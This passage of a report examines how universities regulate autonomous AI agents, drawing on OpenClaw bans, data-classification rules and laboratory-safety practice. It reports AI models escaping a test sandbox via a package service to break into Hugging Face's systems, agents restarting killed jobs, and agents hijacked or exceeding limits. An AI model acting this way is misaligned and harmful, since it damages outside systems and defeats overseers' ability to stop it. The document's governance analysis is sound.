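The office sorts the university's data by the harm a leak would cause, then decides which tools may handle each class. Southern Methodist University in Texas classifies data as public, private or restricted, and its *Using AI Tools with University Data* sets out which AI products people may use with each class.

Before approving a tool, the office looks at its vendor. The University of Central Florida requires a risk assessment before anyone buys or uses a cloud tool for restricted data. It also wants a contract that stops the vendor from training models on that data. The University of Minnesota also reviews the intended use, and does so again if that use changes significantly.

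The office has the most control over managed devices, which are computers that university IT staff configure and monitor remotely. At the University of Colorado Boulder, for example, university computers must be enrolled in management software and send details of their software to a central inventory. An inventory like this can reveal an agent that nobody has reported.

Researchers who need something the rules forbid can ask for an exception. Florida Atlantic University limits short exceptions to its technology policies to 30 days, though they can be extended. For anything longer, the applicant fills in a form from the chief information security officer, justifying the request and listing the safeguards. These longer exceptions last at most a year, and the university renews them only after a new review. Under the University of Louisville's *Policy Exception Management Process*, a committee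 also records the risks the applicant's unit is taking on.

### Helsinki's ban and its research exception

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and works with whichever AI model the user connects. It can browse the web, edit files, run code and send messages, often while the user is doing something else. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) dates the agent's public launch to November 2025. Several universities banned it within months of the launch.

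The University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw and "similar personal autonomous agent platforms" on its centrally managed devices from 7 May 2026, citing ethical, security, data protection and risk management reasons. Its main concern was that OpenClaw's extensive access rights endanger personal data, non-public information and the university's IT systems as a whole. Helsinki concluded that this was more risk than it was willing to accept. It had already found OpenClaw on some managed devices, but had no reports of damage.

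The ban is therefore a precaution based on how the software works. Notices from Chinese universities describe faults that support it. According to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, OpenClaw stores the keys to AI services as plain text and does not require a login by default, so anyone who can reach it over a network can operate it. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* adds that more than 340,000 copies were exposed to the public internet and that some of the available plug-ins were malicious. These are good reasons to keep OpenClaw off a computer that holds student records, but weaker reasons to ban a different agent with safer default settings.

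Helsinki's ban also covers IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot, because an open-source project can reappear under a new name. OpenClaw used to be called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The notice doesn't define "similar", so it is unclear whether Claude Code or Codex would count when run unattended. Ordinary coding agents are probably outside the ban, because the products it names are all alternatives to OpenClaw. It is also unclear from the notice whether a shared cluster is a centrally managed device.

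Researchers who study AI can apply for permission to use OpenClaw from Sasu Tarkoma, the dean of the Faculty of Science. Anyone who gets it must:

- run the agent in an isolated environment;
- give it accounts created for that purpose, with limited rights;
- let it process only open or synthetic data.

The conditions complement each other. Isolation protects other people's files and machines. If the agent has a separate account, someone who steals its password can't use it to open the researcher's email. A separate account should also help staff tell the agent's actions from its owner's, which they often can't do on a cluster. If the data leak despite these measures, the leak does little harm.

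If the student's overnight agent needed this permission, the student would copy the training code into a separate environment that can't reach the laboratory's group storage, and get the agent a new account and model key. The training text would have to be open or synthetic. The run could then go ahead much as planned, because the notice doesn't require a time limit, a spending cap or overnight supervision.

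The exception covers only AI research, so a chemist who wants an agent to manage simulations has no obvious way to apply. The notice also doesn't specify who checks that the environment is isolated. A dean can judge whether the research is worth the risk, but would presumably need security staff to inspect the setup.

### Other bans on OpenClaw

Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that Chinese authorities were restricting OpenClaw on office computers. University responses varied. The checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences allows OpenClaw under conditions, including a login token of at least 32 characters and a low-privilege account. Shanghai Jian Qiao University advises people to isolate the agent and not to install it on their main work computer. Peking University's IT newsletter, *网信工作动态* (2026),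 lists a lecture on OpenClaw and a session for sharing experience with it, both in March.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) was stricter, telling users on 27 March not to install OpenClaw or its variants on any machine connected to the campus network, and not to let any agent process personal data. AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, a less reliable account from a recruitment site, reports that Zhuhai College of Science and Technology imposed a total ban and that Wuhan University of Science and Technology requires prior approval for any use.

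Colorado State University banned OpenClaw from devices it owns or manages, according to Claw Times, a news site that quotes the university's advisory. Researchers can ask the IT help desk for an exception if they document the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the safeguards and how long they will use the agent. Stating the duration is a useful addition to Helsinki's conditions because it tells staff when to check that the agent has been removed.

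Cowell (2026) argues in an Imperial College London blog post, *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?*, that such bans make the problem worse by driving users to variants that are harder to monitor. His evidence is that Chinese developers released clones in the same week that government agencies restricted OpenClaw. This shows that clones appear quickly, but not that university researchers evade bans, and Helsinki's ban covers clones anyway. Cowell would prefer approved research pilots in sandboxes with clear limits on data, and Helsinki's exception for AI researchers already comes close to this.

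### Rules based on data and tools

Most security offices have not banned agents outright. UCF applies its existing data policies to them and publishes a table of the most sensitive data that each tool may process. Health records, payment-card data and export-controlled information have separate columns, because approval for one doesn't count for the others. The table also gives each tool's review status, which is "Conditional" for Claude Code and "Pending Review" for OpenClaw. An earlier document, UCF's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, called OpenClaw insecure and did not approve it for any university system. The new status probably doesn't lift that restriction, but researchers can't tell from the current table alone.

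SMU's table is easier to apply. People may use Claude Code with public data only, and Codex with public and private data if they sign in with a university account. They may also use unlisted coding tools with public data. Yet SMU bars OpenClaw even for public data, and the risk of a leak can't explain this, because the data are already public. SMU bars it because it objects to tools with "system-level access", as it says in its *OIT Quarterly Security Update* (2026). But Claude Code can also run commands on its user's computer. SMU is in effect also judging agents by what they can do, but it doesn't apply this test to every agent that would fail it.

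Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, base data limits on the account through which a person uses the agent. With an ordinary commercial account, an agent may handle only low-risk data. If the university has a contract that protects its data, the agent may also handle moderately sensitive data. Student records and similar personal data require both such a contract and an account that keeps no copies, and no agent may handle high-risk data.

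Much of the Wharton document consists of proposals. One would forbid users from letting an agent work inside their own logged-in session. The agent would have to connect through a separate interface that grants limited access for a limited time and logs each request. Staff could then compare logs to find unapproved agents, since a request recorded by a university system but not by an approved agent service probably came from one. Wharton also considers approval prompts inadequate when the agent decides which actions need approval, unless somebody has explicitly accepted the risk.

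The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, lists seven questions for users to ask before they start an agent. They cover the tool, the data, the level of access, whether the data are sensitive, what could go wrong, human review and whether anyone can check the agent's activity afterwards. Users don't have to send their answers to anyone, so the guidance is closer to Purdue's reliance on the researcher than to approval by an office. By contrast, the University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* tells faculty and staff not to use any agentic feature, in research or elsewhere, unless the institution has explicitly approved it.

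These rules give very different answers for the student's overnight run, even if all its data are public:

| University | What the answer depends on | Overnight run on public data |
|---|---|---|
| University of Helsinki | Type of agent and device | Needs the dean's permission if the ban covers the agent and the cluster |
| SMU | Tool and data class | Allowed with Claude Code or Codex, but not OpenClaw |
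| UCF | Tool, data class and review status | Conditional with Claude Code; OpenClaw awaits review |
| Wharton | Type of account and data class | Allowed with low-risk data, where the guidelines apply |
| UVM | The user's own answers | Student decides, but a person must review high-impact actions |
| University of Missouri System | Institutional approval | Prohibited until the institution approves the agent |

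The answer in SMU's table is the same for one supervised edit as for 45 unsupervised cycles, because it doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or whether anyone is watching. Vermont's rule is stricter because its high-impact actions include data changes and external communications. If an agent overwrote files in group storage at 03:00, someone would therefore have to be awake to review the change.

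### Duties from outside the university

American security offices can also cite laws and contracts that require the university to protect certain data, whatever tool processes them. These requirements considerably strengthen the office's case, but each covers only some agent runs.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers an agent that handles identifiable electronic patient records for a university hospital or another covered unit. The government proposed extensive changes to the rule in January 2025. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports a 14-month delay in the expected decision. The existing rule applies until a new one takes effect, as the law firm Clark Hill advises its clients. If the agent sends patient data to a commercial model, the university may also need a special contract with the provider.

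Financial data rules are less likely to affect an experiment. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires universities to safeguard the financial information they collect when they administer student aid. It would cover an agent that sorts aid applications, but not one that tunes a training program on public text.

Defence research has stricter requirements. Some of it involves controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government material that is not classified. A contract clause requires universities that hold such material for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to follow the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents. The department had also planned to expand outside certification from 10 November 2026. On 13 July, its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended that phase but kept the requirement for universities and other contractors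 to assess themselves.

Despite the suspension, the contract clause, the security standard and the duty to report incidents all remain enforceable, according to *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Troutman. How long the suspension lasts is less clear. Washburn (2026), writing for the University of Nebraska in September, described it as a 60-day pause, whereas Troutman links it to a review by a new task force. EDUCAUSE (2026), the association for university IT, sent its comments to that review in August.

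An agent run comes under the defence rules when it handles controlled information. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, explains that fundamental research is generally outside the certification scheme. But the safeguards still apply if the department decides that some of it is controlled information. A laboratory could therefore run one agent freely on its published results but need a much more secure system for another that reads a sponsor's files.

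The federal research security requirements could cover many more runs. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains that White House guidelines from July 2024 require universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to have a security programme that includes cybersecurity. EDUCAUSE Review's *Cautious Optimism on OSTP Research Cybersecurity Requirements* quotes the central obligation, which is to certify a programme consistent with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, within a year of the guidance's publication.

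Universities have struggled to find out what this means in practice. COGR still listed the cybersecurity standards as pending in September 2025, and EDUCAUSE's *Research Cybersecurity Effective Practices and NSPM-33* (April 2026) called the guidance vague. UW–Madison nevertheless prepared to certify its programme as early as 1 July 2026. Its chief information officer said university policy already required most of the controls.

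EDUCAUSE's *Beyond Regulated Data* warns that the requirements may extend to open science, which has not usually had to meet such rules. This makes them the only duty described here that might affect the student's run on public data. However, they concern the security of the whole research programme, so they would give the office a reason to set rules for agents but wouldn't settle whether it should approve this run.

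### The argument for central approval

The best argument for involving the security office is that an agent can easily move beyond the systems that any one laboratory or computing centre controls. If the student's agent installs a malicious package that steals a key to the laboratory's cloud storage, the research computing centre can stop the agent's jobs but may have no access to the cloud account. The security office is better placed to have the key revoked, look for the same package on other machines and warn the rest of the university. Toronto's security staff published such a warning in February 2026 about a flaw in OpenClaw that outside researchers had found only days earlier.

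A central review also saves a lot of duplicated work. One office can negotiate a contract or examine a product's default settings for thousands of people. Wharton argues that a typical user, even with training, can't reasonably be expected to work out the right controls across several systems. This is a serious objection to Purdue's approach, which leaves much of that judgement to the researcher.

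But a review of a product reveals little about the experiment. A university could have an excellent contract for Claude Code, and the agent could still delete a labmate's files if a student gave it write access to them. Reviews also go out of date, and a busy office could easily fall behind if it has to repeat them after every product change, as Minnesota's does. Open-source agents are even harder to review this way, because there may be no company to sign a contract or answer questions.

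Approval also depends on researchers asking for it. Wharton believes agents are probably already using its systems and that it has no reliable way to detect them. Software on managed devices can block known agents, but students mostly use their own computers.

### An agent with only public data

Data classification can miss a dangerous run. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which attacks a company's server at 02:00, holds only public data. SMU's table would have allowed the run, even with a coding tool that the university had never reviewed. Wharton's guidelines expressly leave out access to systems outside the university. Helsinki's requirement for open or synthetic data would not have prevented the attack either, although its requirement for isolation might have.

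In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, while taking a test of hacking ability, had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials. The danger came from what the models could do and which systems they could reach, so a label on the test data would not have warned anyone. The case is extreme because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, and an ordinary coding agent is much less likely to behave this way. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic also found three incidents involving its own models.

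The office can reply that it has never relied on data classification alone. Rules on network use apply regardless of what data an agent holds, and some, such as NERSC's, already mention agents. A university can also disconnect a machine that is attacking others. So the university could punish the attack under existing rules.

This reply is right about what the rules prohibit, but the rules do little to prevent the attack. Staff can't disconnect anything until they notice the traffic, and the threat of punishment restrains an agent no better here than under Purdue's rules. An attack can also happen without anyone intending harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

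The office could close much of the gap by asking about connections in its data review. The student would list the outside addresses the agent needs, and a firewall would block the rest. For the overnight run, the list might contain only the model provider and a source of software packages, since the student could download any documentation beforehand. This would stop most attacks on outside systems, including those by an agent that a malicious web page had hijacked, but not all of them. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a flaw in the one service that supplied their software packages. For an agent with strong hacking skills, somebody would have to examine the experiment itself before allowing even a connection to a package source.

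## The case for treating agent runs as hazardous laboratory work

Staff in a university's environmental health and safety office routinely examine experiments before they start. They ask what could go wrong and who would be there to deal with it. The same questions apply to an overnight agent run, so a university could use the office's methods even if the office never gains authority over computers.

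### How a safety office controls hazards

The US laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450 (2018), applies to employers that use hazardous chemicals in laboratories. Each must write and carry out a chemical hygiene plan with operating procedures for handling those chemicals and criteria for choosing protective measures. The plan must name the people responsible for it, including a chemical hygiene officer qualified by training or experience. Workers must learn about the hazards when they join a laboratory and again before work that exposes them to new ones. The employer must review the plan at least once a year.

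The plan must also identify the operations that need approval before they begin, but the standard lets the employer choose them. *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, an accident report from the US Chemical Safety Board, explains why. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, created the standard in 1990 because its existing rules suited factories, which use large quantities of chemicals in repetitive processes. Laboratories use small amounts of many chemicals and often change their procedures. Agent research changes even faster, so a rule that listed permitted models and settings would soon be out of date. A rule requiring each laboratory to write down its procedures and the runs that need approval could last for years.

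Laser safety officers have more direct control over individual experiments. Lasers are classified by the injury that the accessible beam could cause. Ontario Tech University's *Laser Safety Program* (2026) describes a Class 3B laser as potentially hazardous to anyone who looks into the beam or its mirror-like reflection. A Class 4 beam can also injure skin and start fires. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard requires a designated laser safety officer wherever either class is in use.

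At Florida International University (FIU), every laser purchase goes through this officer. According to the university's *Laser Safety Manual* (Roelant, 2024), the officer also approves the operating procedures and installation of Class 3B and Class 4 lasers, and any later modification. The officer inspects work areas twice a year, investigates accidents and near misses, and may shut down an unsafe laser. The job requires at least a year's experience of working with lasers or managing their safety. In industry it is often part-time, according to OSHA's technical manual on lasers. A university could similarly make one member of the computing centre's staff responsible for the riskiest agent runs.

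The laser classes also suggest a better way to treat sandboxes. According to OSHA's manual, a high-power laser counts as Class 1, the lowest class, if a protective housing encloses it completely and has interlocks that cut the beam when somebody opens a panel. The operator then needs no further controls. If a technician opens the housing for repairs, stricter controls may apply until somebody closes it again.

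For agents, this would mean classifying a run by what the agent can reach from inside its sandbox. The same model could be low-risk in a closed container and high-risk with a full command line and open web access. If a student opened the sandbox to install a missing package, the run would move to a higher class under the laser rule until the sandbox was closed again.

OSHA's manual advises against relying on protective eyewear as the main defence against lasers. Many accidents have happened to people who had eyewear but weren't wearing it, perhaps because the goggles are often dark and uncomfortable. Approval prompts for agents have a similar weakness, since they interrupt the work and users can often switch them off. A closed sandbox still protects other people's files when the researcher is tired or in a hurry.

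Near-miss reporting may be the easiest laboratory practice to copy. The University of Louisville's *General Safety in Laboratories* requires workers to report near misses to both the principal investigator and the safety office, mainly to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame. A comparable event for an agent would be a delete command that targeted a labmate's folder but failed because the agent lacked permission. The student running the agent loses nothing and has little reason to mention it, but the same command might later delete data in another laboratory with looser permissions.

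A university could adapt the office's main methods like this:

| Method | Laboratory example | Possible version for agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard classes | Laser classes based on the accessible beam | Classes based on the files, keys and networks the agent can reach |
| Written procedure | Operating procedure for work with a hazardous chemical | A page stating the agent's task, permissions and limits |
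| Prior approval | Laser safety officer approves a Class 4 installation | A named reviewer approves runs in the highest class |
| Training | Hazards of the chemicals in the work area | How to set limits and stop everything the agent has started |
| Inspection | Twice-yearly visits to laser laboratories | Tests of sandboxes and spending caps |
| Near-miss reports | Report to the investigator and the safety office | Report failed deletions and exposed keys, even without harm |

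The classes would keep the review workload manageable. Nearly a fifth of the cluster users in the Harvard study ran coding agents, so a reviewer who had to approve every run would soon be signing forms without reading them.

### Bath's standard for unattended experiments

The laboratory rules closest to the student's case are those for unattended experiments. The University of Bath's standard *Unattended Experiments*, by the safety adviser Robarts (2024), applies when an experiment is left for more than two hours with nobody in the laboratory who knows about it, which is close to the definition of an unattended agent run.

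Before leaving, the researcher completes a risk assessment and posts a form as close as possible to the equipment. The model form gives:

- contact details for a primary user, a secondary user and the supervisor;
- the experiment and its hazards;
- the start and end times;
- an emergency shutdown in three clear steps.

The supervisor signs to confirm the risk assessment and to permit the experiment and any out-of-hours work. Anyone should be able to follow the shutdown instructions, because the person who discovers the fault may be a security guard. Robarts suggests adding pictures to show which switches to use.

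The apparatus must also shut down safely by itself if something fails, such as the cooling water or electricity. The researcher should first watch it for at least an hour "under the exact conditions under which it will run". Under the standard, researchers should also remove hazardous materials that the experiment isn't using and consider how a fault would affect other experiments nearby.

The University of the West of Scotland has a similar procedure with more signatures. Its *Authorisation for Unattended Running of Equipment/Apparatus Procedure* (2025) requires two approvals, one from the supervisor or principal investigator and one from the head of school or a delegate, and at least one of these people should have seen the apparatus and the risk assessment. Campus security receives a copy of the form, which describes how the equipment looks and sounds in normal operation. Louisville requires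 the principal investigator's prior approval and suggests that other workers check on the experiment where appropriate.

At all three universities, people who work in or near the laboratory approve ordinary unattended experiments. The safety office doesn't have to sign each form, so researchers can usually get approval without waiting for a central committee.

### The overnight run on Bath's form

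The student could easily complete most of Bath's form. The student would be the primary user, a labmate would be the secondary user, and the supervisor would have to sign. The main hazards would be the model key, web access and write access to group storage. Removing unused materials would mean removing any data or credentials the run doesn't need, such as an old cloud storage key in the student's home folder.

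The three shutdown steps could be ending the agent's session to stop the harness, cancelling any jobs it has already submitted, and revoking its key to prevent further charges if another copy of the program is still running. The order matters because a running agent might resubmit cancelled jobs, much as some agents at Bristol restarted killed tasks.

These steps are harder for a stranger than turning off a heater. On a typical cluster, only the student and the administrators can end the session or cancel the jobs, and only someone who manages the model account can revoke the key. The labmate named on the form might only be able to phone the student. One solution is a small script that checks a shared folder every minute and ends the run if a file named "stop" appears there. The labmate could then stop the agent without the student's password. A low spending cap on the key would limit the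 cost if nobody could revoke it until morning.

A form on the laboratory door would be of little use for a cluster job, because nobody walking past could see that something had gone wrong. The student could instead put a name and phone number in the job's comment field, where the computing staff would see them. If the centre has no staff on duty overnight, an automatic alert would have to wake somebody.

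Failing to a safe state is easier to arrange. The agent might lose its connection to the model provider, fill the disk or stall. A watchdog, a separate program that monitors the run, could end the job if 40 minutes (the normal length of two cycles) passed without a new score. In the earlier example of a stall at 20:00, this would cut the loss from 52 GPU-hours to fewer than three. But the watchdog wouldn't stop an agent that produced a score every 20 minutes while deleting a labmate's files.

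### What an hour of observation misses

If the student starts the agent at 18:00 and watches until 19:00, they see three of the 45 cycles. That is enough to reveal many setup mistakes, such as a wrong folder or a sandbox that didn't start, but it gives much less information about what the agent will do at 03:00.

A distillation that has worked properly for an hour will usually keep working, because the apparatus stays the same. The student's agent, however, rewrites the training program in every cycle and builds on its earlier changes. By early morning it may be running code very different from anything the student saw, or trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist at 19:00.

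Three cycles would be a small sample even if the risk stayed constant. Suppose each cycle independently has a 2% chance of including a harmful action. The student would have about a 6% chance of seeing one during the first hour. The chance of at least one in the remaining 42 cycles would be about 57%.

Bath's standard also requires a new form and a new risk assessment if a researcher modifies the experiment or its procedure. Taken literally, the rule would mean doing both every 20 minutes, which is similar to Arizona's approval of individual actions but with more paperwork. Dropping the rule would be unwise, though, because a change can introduce a hazard that the original assessment didn't consider.

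A workable compromise is to approve a range of changes in advance. The form could allow the agent to edit one file and run it within fixed limits on time, storage and network access. Changing those limits would require a new form. The student could use part of the first hour to test the limits, for example by trying to write to a labmate's folder from inside the sandbox. This test is more informative than watching the agent behave well for three cycles, because if the attempt fails then, it should also fail at 03:00, whatever code the agent has written by that time.

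### Where the safety office has authority

A computing centre could adopt such a form without involving the safety office. The safety office itself may not be able to impose it, because the laws behind its work mainly concern physical harm. The US laboratory standard covers only hazardous chemicals, and it excludes laboratory uses that could not expose an employee to them. Even for chemicals, it doesn't bind every university. CSB explains that Texas Tech, a public university, wrote its chemical hygiene plan voluntarily because Texas had not extended workplace safety rules to public employees.

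British safety documents have similar limits. The University of Bath's *Unattended experiments safety standard* page describes the standard's scope as laboratory and workshop experiments, including analytical equipment. Robarts cites the Health and Safety at Work Act and the rules on hazardous substances as part of the standard's legal basis. The UWS procedure covers equipment that could cause a fire, an explosion, flying components or a release of chemicals, gas or water, but expressly excludes servers designed to run continuously. None of these documents covers an agent that works only on computers, so the case for putting the safety office in charge of the student's run rests on analogy.

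A university can set safety rules that go further than the law requires, as FIU has done for lasers. OSHA has no comprehensive laser standard, although a few states regulate lasers, and the ANSI standard is voluntary unless an organisation requires it. FIU adopted the ANSI standard and has a committee that can refuse or withdraw permission to use a laser. A university could adopt rules for agents in the same way and assign them to any office it chose.

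But the laser rules have legal support that agent rules would lack. OSHA can still penalise an employer for an unsafe laser under the general duty to protect workers from serious hazards. A deleted dataset injures nobody, so a workplace safety regulator would have little reason to intervene. A safety officer who can assess a Class 4 laser may also not know how to test a software container. For purely digital runs, it would probably be better for the computing centre to apply the safety office's methods, with some advice from safety staff.

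### Agents that operate instruments

The safety office has a much stronger claim when an agent controls laboratory equipment. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for such laboratories, points out that traditional laboratory safety assumes a person will be present at critical moments. A trained chemist can intervene when they recognise that a reaction is about to overheat. A language model can write a command that the equipment accepts but is dangerous to carry out.

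One of the defences in *Safe-SDL* is a mathematical filter between the AI and the equipment. Engineers describe the laboratory's state, including its temperatures and pressures, as x and define a function h(x) that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. When the AI outputs an action u_AI, the filter finds the permitted action u that minimises the squared distance ‖u − u_AI‖² while preventing h(x) from falling too quickly. The filter therefore changes only unsafe actions, and by no more than necessary.

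This guarantee requires an accurate model of how the equipment responds. Engineers can write equations for a heater, but they have no comparable model of what an arbitrary command will do to a file system full of other people's work, so the filter can't be used on a cluster unchanged. *Safe-SDL* also proposes simulating and checking each operation before carrying it out, which would be easier to adapt for some commands. For example, a cluster could list the files that a delete command would remove before running it.

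Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto tried an arrangement close to the modified Bath form on a real instrument. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, they connected an agent based on Claude Opus 5 to a machine that separates chemical mixtures and identifies their components. Chemists prepared 28 small samples to compare ways of making a dye. The agent drafted limits on the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples it could use. A researcher approved the limits once and separately enabled the agent to act. The agent could then choose and submit measurements without further approval, but only through software that checked every request.

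In one stretch, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Over the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including an injection requested before the researcher had enabled the agent to act. Three others were identical repeats that could have become a runaway loop.

All 12 refusals happened in the first 52 minutes. This somewhat supports Bath's hour of observation, because problems with permissions and coordination seem to have appeared early. But this was only one campaign, and the agent was measuring samples that people had already prepared, so its later hours were probably more repetitive than 42 cycles of newly written code would be.

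The campaign also had safety weaknesses. Liu and colleagues never used the emergency stop. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The software had no procedure for amending an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the record, outside the approval step. Bath's standard would require a new form for such a change. Liu and colleagues also describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical", because the software controls what reaches the instrument but doesn't assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

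Automating that chemical judgement is difficult. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate written laboratory rules into automatic checks on robots. A rule against mixing an acid with bleach, for example, becomes a check on what is already in the destination container. In simulated laboratory tasks, the full system reduced the rate of unsafe events to 23.8%, from 39.5% when an untrained version of the model translated the rules. That is still far too high for an unattended laboratory, so somebody who understands the chemistry would still have to approve the experiment.

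### Safety rules that laboratories did not follow

Clear authority and written rules have not always protected people in chemistry laboratories. On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer a liquid that ignites in air. The plunger came out and the liquid set her clothing on fire. She died of her burns 18 days later. Baudendistel (2009) found, in the state's *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*, that she was not wearing a lab coat and had not received the necessary training.

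UCLA's safety policy gave duties to everyone from the chancellor to the principal investigators, and its laboratory manual required investigators to decide what protective clothing their staff needed. But Baudendistel found that the university knew its laboratory workers didn't routinely wear lab coats.

A safety inspection had identified this problem in the same laboratory two months before the fire. California's workplace safety agency cited UCLA for failing to correct the faults, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*. The Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported* says that the lack of a protective coat had also contributed to a graduate student's burns the year before. The university might have acted sooner if that accident had been reported.

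UCLA was slow to change even after Sangji's death. A state review in August 2009 found that the university had still not implemented its rules on protective clothing and training, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2012). The state fined UCLA about $68,000 in February 2010, and the chemistry department required its researchers to wear flame-resistant coats nearly two months later.

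The inspection at UCLA found the hazard, but nobody made the laboratory correct it before work continued. An inspection of agent runs could fail the same way. If staff find that a sandbox lets the agent write to other people's folders, their report will do little good unless somebody can keep the agent switched off until the laboratory fixes the sandbox.

Two principal investigators at Texas Tech University had told some of their students to make no more than 100 milligrams of an explosive compound at a time. They never wrote this limit down and assumed that senior students would pass it on, but none of the students whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. In January 2010, two students made about 10 grams, roughly 100 times as much, without consulting the investigators. No written rule required them to ask first. The compound detonated while one of them was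 stirring it. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

The students had sensible scientific reasons for making more. They needed enough material for several tests and worried that separate batches might differ. An agent might have an equally good reason to exceed a limit, such as getting a more reliable score from a longer training run. Computing centres can enforce limits more easily than chemistry laboratories, because a scheduler can reject a job that requests 100 times the agreed resources.

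Texas Tech also had a written chemical hygiene plan, but its requirements for written procedures and prior approval didn't extend to explosions. The university had modelled the plan on the federal laboratory standard, which concentrates on exposure to harmful substances. Similarly, if a university copied a laboratory form for agent runs, a supervisor might carefully assess the risks of fire and flooding, then sign a form that left out network access and keys. The safety office can supply the procedure, but people who understand agents would have to write the list of hazards.

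CSB also found that Texas Tech had not always recorded earlier accidents or shared their lessons, and that the principal investigators, the department and the university had not overseen the work adequately. The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded the research, had set no safety conditions specific to it. After the explosion, the universities in the research programme voluntarily stopped work on explosive materials while they made changes and independent experts audited their procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere.

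CSB (2011) asked the American Chemical Society to write guidelines for evaluating hazards in research laboratories. It also recommended that Texas Tech enforce its chemical hygiene plan and ensure that people at all levels knew and followed it. Another recommendation called for a system for reporting incidents and near misses. The university began to develop one, and CSB accepted its response.

These two accidents are a strong argument against relying on a form alone, although they can't show how often safety rules succeed, because investigators seldom write reports about experiments that went well. A computing centre could at least reserve a separate queue for overnight agent runs and have the scheduler reject any job without an approved form number, although this wouldn't ensure that the supervisor had read the form before signing it.

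## The case for containment designed for each experiment

University researchers experimented with programs that spread by themselves decades before AI agents existed. One experiment, in 1983, had official permission and ended in a ban. In 1988, a student released another self-spreading program without asking anyone, which led to a university inquiry.

### Cohen's virus experiments

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wrote a program that copied itself into other programs and gave him the access rights of whoever ran them. His professor, Leonard Adleman, named it a virus. Cohen hid it in a new tool for displaying folders and announced the tool on the computer's bulletin board. Cohen (1984) reports in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he gained full control of the machine in under an hour in each of five trials, including one that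 took under five minutes.

Adleman told WeLiveSecurity (2017), the news site of the security company ESET, that Cohen used the computer science department's computer, which all the faculty, students and administrators shared. Adleman had asked the department's chairman for permission, and the chairman answered, "Sure, why not?" Zandi (2014), in the USC article *Computer Virus*, writes that Cohen was a systems administrator on the computer. Both accounts could be true, but Cohen probably couldn't authorise the trials alone, because in his own account, written within a year of them, he describes permission as something he had to obtain. None of these accounts mentions the consent of the other users, whose files were at risk.

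Cohen limited the experiment himself. He triggered every infection by hand, recorded where the virus went, damaged nothing and cleaned the files afterwards. After hearing the results, the administrators still banned all further security experiments on their system. The ban even covered a planned tool for tracing viruses. Cohen objected that such a ban stops only honest researchers, because people who intend harm will ignore it. He was probably right about attackers, but administrators also have to worry about honest researchers' mistakes, especially on a machine that a whole department needs.

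A different arrangement worked better in July 1984, when Cohen got two weeks on another organisation's Univac 1108 computer, with a disk, terminal, printer and accounts reserved for the experiment. A mistake could hardly have reached anyone else's files. The hosts agreed in principle within hours, though the details took months. About ten people, including administrators and security officers, watched the demonstration.

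### Cornell's inquiry into the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, an independent program that copies itself from one computer to another. It reached thousands of machines and disrupted internet connections for many days, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*. Cornell's provost appointed a commission, and Meredith (1989) summarised its report in the university's newspaper under the title *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*.

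The commission found that Morris had acted alone and with "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. Comer (1989) posted a fuller copy of the article, which lists the other main findings. Morris had violated the computer science department's policies against computer abuse. He had a copy of them but had apparently skipped the meetings that explained them. Nobody else at Cornell knew about the worm, and the university learned of his involvement when the Washington Post called.

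Morris probably wanted the worm to spread widely, but the commission found no evidence that he meant it to replicate uncontrollably. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission believed he clearly should have known it would.

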